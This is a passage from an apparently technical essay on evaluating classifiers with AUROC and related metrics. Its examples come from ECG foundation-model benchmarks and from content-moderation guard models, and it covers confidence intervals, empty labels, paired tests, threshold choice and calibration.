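Berger and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrap, with 1,000 redrawn test sets. This works well for common labels, but the intervals can be badly wrong for the rarest ones. The label for premature complexes (early heartbeats) has one positive in the FORM test set. KED's AUROC on it was 0.97, with an interval of 0.96 to 0.98, and MERL's was 0.76, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.79. These intervals are the narrowest among the rare labels, but the formula gives a standard error of about 0.24 for a single positive at an AUROC of 0.85.

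The bootstrap can only redraw examples that are already in the test set, so every redrawn set with a positive contains the same one. The interval therefore reflects only the uncertainty from the negatives. It describes where each model ranked one patient's recording, and we can learn very little from it about how the models would rank other patients with premature complexes.

With three positives, the intervals are wide but still limited by how those three rank. In about 9% of the resampled sets that have any positives, every positive is a copy of the lowest-ranked one, so the bottom of a 95% interval is roughly the share of negatives that this recording outscores. The top is roughly the share that the highest-ranked one outscores. KED's interval for ST elevation runs from 0.30 to 0.94, but a fourth patient with ST elevation could have ranked below that range.

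### What AUROC missed on a label with 54 positives

Besides rarity, another reason to look at individual labels is that two models with similar AUROCs can have very different AUPRCs. Complete left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, has 54 positives in the test set for another PTB-XL task. D-BETA and CLOCS both had nearly perfect AUROCs on this label, 0.999 and 0.984, but their AUPRCs were 0.970 and 0.676.

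The test set has about 2,100 negatives for this label. An AUROC of 0.984 means that, on average, 1.6% of them, or about 34 patients, score higher than a positive. With an AUROC of 0.999, about two do. Because there are only 54 positives, 34 false positives make a big difference to precision. The two AUPRCs are comparable because they are for the same label.

On this label, the encoder with random weights had an AUROC of 0.973, which was worse than CLOCS, and an AUPRC of 0.880, which was much better. It seems to have ranked most of the positives near the top and a few very low. It also did better than one might expect on other tasks. On PTB-XL's five broad diagnoses, its macro AUROC was 0.861, against 0.821 for CLOCS and 0.824 for HeartLang. At predicting heart failure within a year, it scored 0.78, against 0.75 for CLOCS and 0.83 for KED and MERL.

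Berger and colleagues tested 36 more random encoders, with different designs and ways of preparing the signal, to check whether this baseline was a lucky result. On the five broad diagnoses, the ResNet encoders averaged 0.87 and the ViT encoders averaged 0.76, so the design matters, but neither average is close to 0.5. An evaluator who trains probes on a language model's activations could run the same check with an untrained copy of the model.

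Berger and colleagues make four recommendations for multi-label benchmarks:

- Treat macro averages as a coarse summary, and report AUROC and AUPRC for each label.
- Report bootstrap confidence intervals as well as point estimates.
- Use paired comparisons when claiming that one model beats another.
- Exclude labels with too few test examples from the quantitative evaluation.

They accept that dozens of labels won't fit in a paper's main text, and suggest reporting the most important diagnoses there and the full results in the supplement. Researchers in the field should agree in advance on which diagnoses are most important, so that nobody can pick the labels that suit their model.

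### Labels without any positives

AUROC is undefined for a label with no positives or no negatives, because there are no positive-negative pairs to compare and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Common software libraries handle this case in different ways.

TorchMetrics gives a label with no positive examples an AUROC of 0. Lightning AI's *AUROC*, the library's documentation, includes an example with five classes and four test examples, none of them from the fifth class. The AUROCs are 1, 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, and the macro average is 0.53. Without the fifth class, the average would be 0.67. The documentation for an older version calls the score "meaningless" in this case and says that the library gives a warning.

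TorchEval, another library for the same purpose, uses 0.5. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.functional.classification.auroc*, the macro average includes that 0.5 like any other result.

Since December 2024, scikit-learn has returned NaN ("not a number") with a warning for the AUROC of an empty label, one with no positive examples, according to its *Version 1.6* (2024). A plain mean is NaN if any score in it is, so one empty label can make the whole macro average NaN. The weighted average avoids this, at least in the older scikit-learn code in Debian's *_base.py*, because an empty label has zero weight and the code replaces its score with 0.

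Another library, permetrics, raises an error because, according to *ROC AUC Score*, a NaN would be uninterpretable. In the chemistry library scikit-fingerprints, the user can choose an error, a NaN or a fixed value such as 0.5 or 1.0 (*skfp.metrics.auroc score*). The default is NaN, which makes cross-validation skip that part of the data.

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 on each of 13 labels, and a fourteenth label is empty:

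| What happens to the empty label | Macro average |
|---|---|
| It counts as 0 | 0.79 |
| It counts as 0.5 | 0.825 |
| It counts as 1.0 | 0.86 |
| The evaluator leaves it out | 0.85 |
| It is NaN | NaN |
| The software raises an error | no result |

If every model is scored with the same library on the same test set, the order of the models doesn't change, and the gaps between them shrink by a fourteenth at most. Comparing results from two papers that used different libraries is a problem.

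The effect can be large. CSN, another ECG dataset, lists 63 labels. Berger and colleagues excluded 13 because they have no positives and two more because they have fewer than three. D-BETA's macro AUROC on the other 48 was 0.947. If the 13 empty labels had been included and counted as 0, it would have been 0.745, lower than the 0.763 of the encoder with random weights. Counting them as 0.5 would have given 0.85.

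Empty labels can also appear during the bootstrap. If a label has one positive in a large test set, about 37% of the redrawn sets will have none, and with three positives, about 5% will. Software that fills in an AUROC of 0 for these sets without warning extends the interval downwards. KED's narrow interval for premature complexes suggests that Berger and colleagues skipped these sets.

### Blank cells in moderation results

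Moderation benchmarks have the same gaps. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor to Singapore's LionGuard model. Its policy has six kinds of harm, four of which have two levels of severity, so the table of results per category has ten columns. A dash in the table means either that the system doesn't support the category or that the benchmark has no positives for it. The metric is F1, not AUROC, but an evaluator who wants an average faces the same choice.

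These two cases call for different treatment. SimpleSafetyTests, a set of unsafe prompts, has no results for any system in the five columns for hate, insults and sexual content. It can't test those categories, so it is fair to leave them out of an average. RabakBench, which tests localised content from Singapore, can test every category, since each column has a result for at least one system. But Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has no result for four of the columns, and OpenAI's moderation service has none for two.

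Leaving out the categories a system doesn't support rewards it for narrow coverage. Tan and colleagues don't average the columns, but if a reader does, the ranking depends on how they treat the dashes that mark unsupported categories. If the average skips them, Azure is slightly ahead on RabakBench, with a mean F1 of 45.6 (out of 100) against OpenAI's 44.2. If they count as 0, OpenAI is ahead by 35.4 to 27.4. For AUROC, the natural value for an unsupported category is 0.5, because a system with no score for a category effectively gives every message the same score.

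The SimpleSafetyTests and SORRY-Bench benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so F1 scores on them reflect recall, as Tan and colleagues note. LionGuard 2's F1 of 100.0 on SimpleSafetyTests therefore means only that it caught every unsafe prompt. The AUROC for safe against unsafe prompts is undefined on both benchmarks, but one-vs-rest AUROCs can be computed for the categories that appear, using prompts from the other categories as negatives.

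Tan and colleagues also had native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil write 391 test cases, and asked them to add cases until every label had at least five. This guarantees that each label has positives, but the AUROCs can still be imprecise. For a label with 5 positives among the 108 Tamil cases, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.85 is 0.11.

### Testing whether one model beats another

Two models are usually tested on the same examples, and a good comparison makes use of this. If a drug message is written in obscure slang, both models will probably score it too low, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together when the test examples change. The difference between their AUROCs is therefore more stable than either AUROC alone.

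Suppose two models have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.89 on a label with 100 positives, each with a standard error of about 0.025. Their confidence intervals overlap, and if the errors were independent, the difference of 0.04 would have a standard error of 0.035, which isn't convincing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is:

0.025 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.016

The difference is now 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is probably real. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good.

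The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two models' AUROCs without a formula. For each redrawn test set, the evaluator computes both models' AUROCs and records the difference. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evidence favours one of the models. The same procedure works for the difference between two macro averages.

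The paired permutation test starts by assuming that the two models are interchangeable. For each example, the evaluator flips a coin and swaps the two models' scores if it lands heads. The evaluator then computes the difference in AUROC on the shuffled scores and repeats the whole process about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce such a difference, the p-value is 0.012.

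Swapping makes sense only if the two sets of scores are on the same scale. One language model might give token probabilities close to 0 or 1 while another states confidences between 60% and 95%, and mixing them would produce a ranking that neither model made. Replacing each model's scores with their ranks before swapping puts them on the same scale and leaves both AUROCs unchanged.

Berger and colleagues used the permutation test to compare each encoder with the best one, then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. They treated an encoder as tied with the best if its corrected p-value was above 0.05 on any metric. By this criterion, KED and D-BETA were often indistinguishable on the standard benchmarks.

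"Not significantly different" can also mean that there was too little data. With three positives, there are only eight ways to swap their scores between the two models. If one model ranks all three higher, two of the eight (swapping none and swapping all) give a gap about as large as the real one. The p-value therefore stays well above 0.05 however big the gap is, so the permutation test can't detect an improvement on such a label.

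### Does dropping rare labels hide the ones that matter most?

One objection to the fourth recommendation is that the rare labels are often the serious ones. In the PTB-XL test set, a cut-off of 10 positives would remove posterior myocardial infarction (a type of heart attack), which has two positives, and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (a heart rhythm disorder), which has eight. In moderation, it would tend to remove self-harm or child exploitation and keep insults. Many evaluators choose the macro average so that rare labels count as much as common ones, and dropping them defeats that purpose.

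I think the objection is right that patients with rare conditions matter, but keeping a rare label in the average doesn't protect them. With two positives, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.85 is about 0.17, so a model could be much worse than another on that label and still score higher by luck. Keeping the label also gives readers the impression that someone has tested the model on heart attacks of this type. The danger in dropping it is that readers won't notice it is missing.

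An evaluator can avoid both problems by leaving the rare label out of the average and reporting its result separately in the paper. For a label with two positives, the most informative result is the share of negatives that each positive outscores. These two shares take up less space than an AUROC with its confidence interval, and readers can't mistake them for a precise measurement.

The cut-off is arbitrary. An AUROC estimated from ten positives still has a standard error of 0.077, and one of the labels that Berger and colleagues kept in FORM has 11. The FORM results also show that moving the cut-off can change which model scores highest, so evaluators should set it before they see any scores.

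The solution is to find more positives. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 23 positives give a standard error of 0.05, and about 94 give 0.025. Because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, adding positives doesn't distort it as long as they resemble those that will occur in use. Handwritten cases like the ones Tan and colleagues commissioned may be harder or easier than real messages.

An evaluator can sometimes get more positives for a rare label from the training and validation sets. PTB-XL has 17 recordings of posterior myocardial infarction, but 13 are in the training set and two are in the validation set, leaving two for testing. An encoder with a trained classifier needs the training and validation examples, but a language model that only gets a prompt does not. An evaluator could therefore test the language model on all 17, except any used to choose the wording of the prompt, and cut the standard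 error from about 0.17 to 0.06.

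## Does a high average AUROC mean that the model classifies well?

A model with a high average AUROC can still classify badly. A high average means that, within each label, the model usually scores positives above negatives. To classify messages, a platform also needs a rule that turns scores into decisions, usually a threshold for each label in a multi-label task and picking the highest-scoring class in a multi-class task. AUROC doesn't test either rule, so the invented three-class model could have perfect AUROCs and still pick the wrong class for two messages out of three.

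### Fifteen classes of prompts

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski et al., 2026) reports both AUROC and accuracy. Its method, MLPM, averages a language model's internal activations over the training prompts in each class to get a "prototype" for that class. It then scores a new prompt by its distance from each prototype, combining several layers of the network. One experiment uses 15 classes from the moderation dataset WildGuardMix, 14 for categories of harm and one for safe prompts.

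| Language model | AUROC | Safe/unsafe accuracy | 15-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.662 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.655 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.834 | 0.849 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.653 |

About 56% of the test prompts are benign, so a classifier that labelled every prompt safe would have a 15-class accuracy of about 0.56. Llama's accuracy is 0.662, only ten points higher. If the safe/unsafe accuracy counts every harm category as "unsafe", the gap between Llama's two accuracies is the share of prompts that it correctly classified as unsafe but put in the wrong harm category. This share is 17% of all prompts, or more than a third of the harmful ones.

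Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't state how they averaged the AUROC. It could be a macro or a weighted average, computed one-vs-rest or one-vs-one, or it could be a single AUROC for safe against unsafe. The four AUROCs are also too close together to rank the models. OLMo2 has the lowest AUROC but the highest accuracy on both measures, so someone choosing a model by AUROC would not have picked the most accurate one.

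### Choosing a threshold on validation data

To choose a threshold for one label, the evaluator scores a labelled validation set, computes a metric such as F1 at every possible threshold, and keeps the best one. In the five-message example used to draw the ROC curve, F1 is 0.67 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.50 at 0.65 and 0.80 at 0.5, so the evaluator would choose 0.5. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 does equally well on those five messages, but these thresholds may perform differently on new ones. Flach and colleagues, defending AUROC, also note that the best threshold on validation data can be a poor one on the test set.

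This gets much worse for rare labels. Suppose a platform wants to catch 90% of self-harm messages and sets the threshold so that it catches 90% of the positives in the validation set. With 100 positives, the threshold will usually catch between 82% and 94% of new self-harm messages. With 10 positives, the range is 56% to 97%. The label's AUROC could be excellent in both cases.

The evaluator can instead set the threshold using the negatives, which are plentiful even when the label is rare. To flag at most 1% of 1,000 negatives, the evaluator puts the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score among them. The false positive rate on new messages will then usually be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The evaluator still needs positives to estimate what fraction of them this threshold catches.

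Using one threshold for all harms can miss many prompts in some categories. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues used MLPM only to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, 24% of the prompts about social stereotypes and 19% of the sexual prompts got past the versions built on all four language models, but no violent prompt did. To catch more of the stereotype prompts, a platform would need a lower threshold for them, which requires a separate score for that category.

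In a multi-class task, the evaluator can subtract a separate threshold from each class's scores before picking the highest-scoring class, and tune these thresholds on validation data. This would fix the predictions of the three-class model with perfect AUROCs, but each rare class needs enough validation examples to tune its threshold.

### True positive rate at 1% false positives

Some papers report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, often written TPR@1%FPR. This is the height of the ROC curve near its left edge, and AUROC is a poor guide to it. Suppose 2% of the negatives score above every positive and the other 98% score below every positive. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a false positive rate of 1% the model identifies none of the positives.

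*Beyond the Final Actor*, the April 2026 paper on detecting text that language models wrote or edited, reports this metric for each of four classes, along with the average over the classes. Here are four of the detectors, with all figures in percent:

| Detector | Macro AUROC | Human | Polished by AI | Written by AI | AI text made to look human | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
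| LF-Motifs | 98.2 | 96.7 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| RACE | 98.0 | 99.0 | 83.6 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 83.1 |
| DeTeCtive | 95.7 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 44.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.2 | 99.4 | 68.1 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 75.4 |

DeTeCtive has a higher AUROC than RoBERTa, but at this threshold its true positive rate is exactly zero for two of the classes. These zeros suggest ties at the top score, a problem that stated confidences also have. RACE, the paper's own method, has a slightly lower AUROC than LF-Motifs but a much higher average true positive rate.

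Like a macro AUROC, the average can obscure differences between classes. DeTeCtive's 44.0 doesn't represent its performance on any class, and RACE's 83.1 doesn't show that DeTeCtive is slightly better at spotting AI text made to look human. That class matters most to a university that allows students to polish their essays with AI but forbids them to disguise AI text.

The average true positive rate can also fall much more than AUROC does. When the researchers trained RACE on three kinds of text and tested it on essays, which it had not seen in training, its AUROC fell only two points from the main result, to 95.9, while its average true positive rate fell 23 points, to 59.7.

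A 1% limit on the false positive rate for each label can still allow many false alarms overall. A moderation model that flags 1% of harmless messages on each of 14 labels will flag about 13% of harmless messages on at least one label if the errors are independent. The average also depends on a separate threshold for each label, set from the test set's negatives, so a deployed model with thresholds from older data may do worse.

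### Are guard models' probabilities calibrated?

Thresholds would be easier to choose if a score of 0.8 meant that the label applied 80% of the time. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested whether this holds for nine open-source guard models on 12 datasets of user prompts or chatbot responses. Because the models use different lists of harms, they tested only the choice between safe and unsafe. They rescaled the probabilities of the two answer tokens to add up to 1 and used the probability of the model's chosen answer as its confidence.

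Their measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 80 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, of which 75% are correct, and 20 with a confidence of 0.60, of which 60% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

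| Guard model | Average ECE on prompts | Average ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| HarmBench-Llama | not tested | 28.0% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | not tested | 17.8% |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 11.4% |

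Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and every model in the table exceeds that. Average ECE was highest for the first Llama Guard on prompts and for HarmBench-Llama on responses, but ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The models were usually overconfident, and most of the predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

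On prompts that use jailbreaks (tricks to get around a model's safety training), WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Its decisions were mostly right, but its confidence was a poor guide to how likely they were to be right.

A low ECE doesn't show that a model is useful either. If 4% of messages are about drugs, a model that answers "no" to every message with 96% confidence has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

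### Why miscalibration breaks a shared threshold

Suppose a model's scores for the drugs label are calibrated, but each of its scores for the guns label is the cube of the true probability. A message with a 70% chance of being about guns then gets 0.34. Cubing keeps the messages in the same order, so the guns AUROC is the same as it would be with calibrated scores. But a platform that flags every score above 0.5 will flag messages that are more than 50% likely to be about drugs, while messages about guns must be more than 79% likely. To flag gun messages above 50% too, the platform would need a guns threshold of 0.125.

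Picking the highest-scoring class also goes wrong, because it compares the shrunken scores for guns with the calibrated scores for drugs. MedGemma's chest X-ray questions are a real example of mismatched scales, since their best thresholds were far apart.

AUROC is unaffected only if the distortion is the same for every example of a label. If a model is far more overconfident on jailbreak prompts than on ordinary ones, mixing the two kinds of prompt changes the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC.

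Liu and colleagues tried to repair the probabilities without retraining the models. One method, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant chosen on validation data, which makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. With two possible answers, it changes neither the decisions at a threshold of 0.5 nor the AUROC. With three or more classes, each example's top class stays the same, but the ranking of examples by their probability for a label can change, because each example's probabilities must add up to 1. With XSTest as the validation set, temperature scaling cut the first Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3%, but raised MD-Judge's on responses from 11.4% to 14.5%.

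Contextual calibration needs no validation data. It measures a model's bias by running the model on an empty message, then divides the model's other probabilities by the ones from that message. The bias can be large: the defensive version of Aegis-Guard gave a blank prompt only a 29% chance of being safe, while WildGuard gave it 99.5%. With two answers, this correction moves every score in the same direction without changing their order, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold and doesn't change the AUROC. Contextual calibration helped most of the models on prompts but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

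### Hand's objection

Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC, although it covers all thresholds, in effect weights them differently for each model.

With calibrated scores, the best threshold follows from the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, so 0.1 suits a user for whom a miss is nine times as bad. An evaluator who doesn't know the ratio can average the loss over many possible ratios, with a weight on each. Hand showed that AUROC is such an average, and that the weights are the model's own distribution of scores. With π for the prevalence:

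average loss = 2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUROC)

Suppose two models are calibrated on a balanced sub-task, but model A gives every message a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, while model B's scores are all between 0.4 and 0.6. Model A's AUROC reflects only users for whom one kind of error is more than nine times as bad as the other, while model B's reflects only users for whom neither error is more than 1.5 times as bad. Hand argues that this makes no sense, because how bad it is to miss a self-harm message doesn't depend on which model missed it. In a macro average over seven labels, each model has seven such sets of weights on users.

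Hand also notes that when two ROC curves cross, the model with the higher AUROC can be worse at nearly every threshold that anyone would use. Crossing is common. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best at every threshold.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. The default weights, a Beta(2,2) distribution, are largest where the two errors are about equally bad. That is a strange assumption for rare and serious harms, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes an asymmetric default for unbalanced problems. Any default is still a choice, so Hand recommends that researchers also report the H measure with weights that reflect their own view of how bad each error is.

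Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, accept that the reply by Flach and colleagues, described earlier, makes AUROC coherent. But they doubt that many users set the threshold at the score of a randomly drawn example. They also show that the original problem doesn't depend on costs, since it also appears when the evaluator averages the share of correct decisions over possible thresholds.

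They do find a case in which AUROC makes sense. Suppose a team of moderators can review only a certain share of messages and always takes the highest-scoring ones, but nobody knows yet how large the share will be. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the share of harmful messages that they catch is, on average:

average recall = π ÷ 2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

With a prevalence of 4% and an AUROC of 0.90, the average recall is 0.884 if a moderation team is equally likely to review any share of the messages. But no team is as likely to review 90% of messages as 2%. If the team knows that it will review at most 5%, a partial AUROC or the recall within the 5% of messages with the highest scores is a better guide.

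I think Hand is right that AUROC is a poor estimate of the losses a user will face, but that doesn't make it a bad measure of ranking. I would therefore compare the ROC curves in the region where the model will operate.

### When AUROC is the right choice

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) matches metrics to decisions based on two distinctions. The first is whether each message gets its own decision or there is a fixed number of messages to flag. The second is whether the evaluator already knows the threshold or that number.

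| | Known in advance | Not known yet |
|---|---|---|
| Each message gets its own decision | Net benefit | Brier score or log loss |
| A fixed number of messages to flag | Precision or recall among the flagged messages | AUROC or AUPRC |

Net benefit is the number of correct flags minus the number of false alarms weighted by their harm relative to a miss, all divided by the number of messages. The hypothetical drugs classifier described earlier had 450 correct flags and 150 false alarms on 13,997 messages. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, its net benefit is (450 − 150/9) ÷ 13,997, or 0.031. A perfect classifier would get 0.040.

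The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. It equals the average loss when every relative weighting of false positives and false negatives is equally likely and users set the threshold to match their weighting. Flores and colleagues also derive a version that covers only a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

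Automated moderation usually belongs in the top row, so by this scheme the Brier score would be a better choice than AUROC. But the Brier score treats a model's scores as probabilities, and the guard models' scores are poor probability estimates. A model that ranks examples very well but has badly scaled scores would get a poor Brier score, even though it might only need a new threshold to classify well.

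AUROC is a good choice when someone else will set the threshold later. The developer of an open-weight guard model doesn't know whether a platform for children or a forum for novelists will use it, and each can choose thresholds on its own data. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the classes before anyone has tuned a threshold. It also works well for comparing two prompts or scoring methods for the same model, or for testing whether a model's activations contain information about a concept, as the probing studies do. Those studies involve no decision, so there is no need to weigh false positives against false negatives.

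If the evaluator already knows the threshold, the results at that threshold matter more than the AUROC, and McKinney and colleagues advise setting it before the study. For a model that has to pick one of 15 categories, the closest test is to let it pick and count how often it is right in each category.
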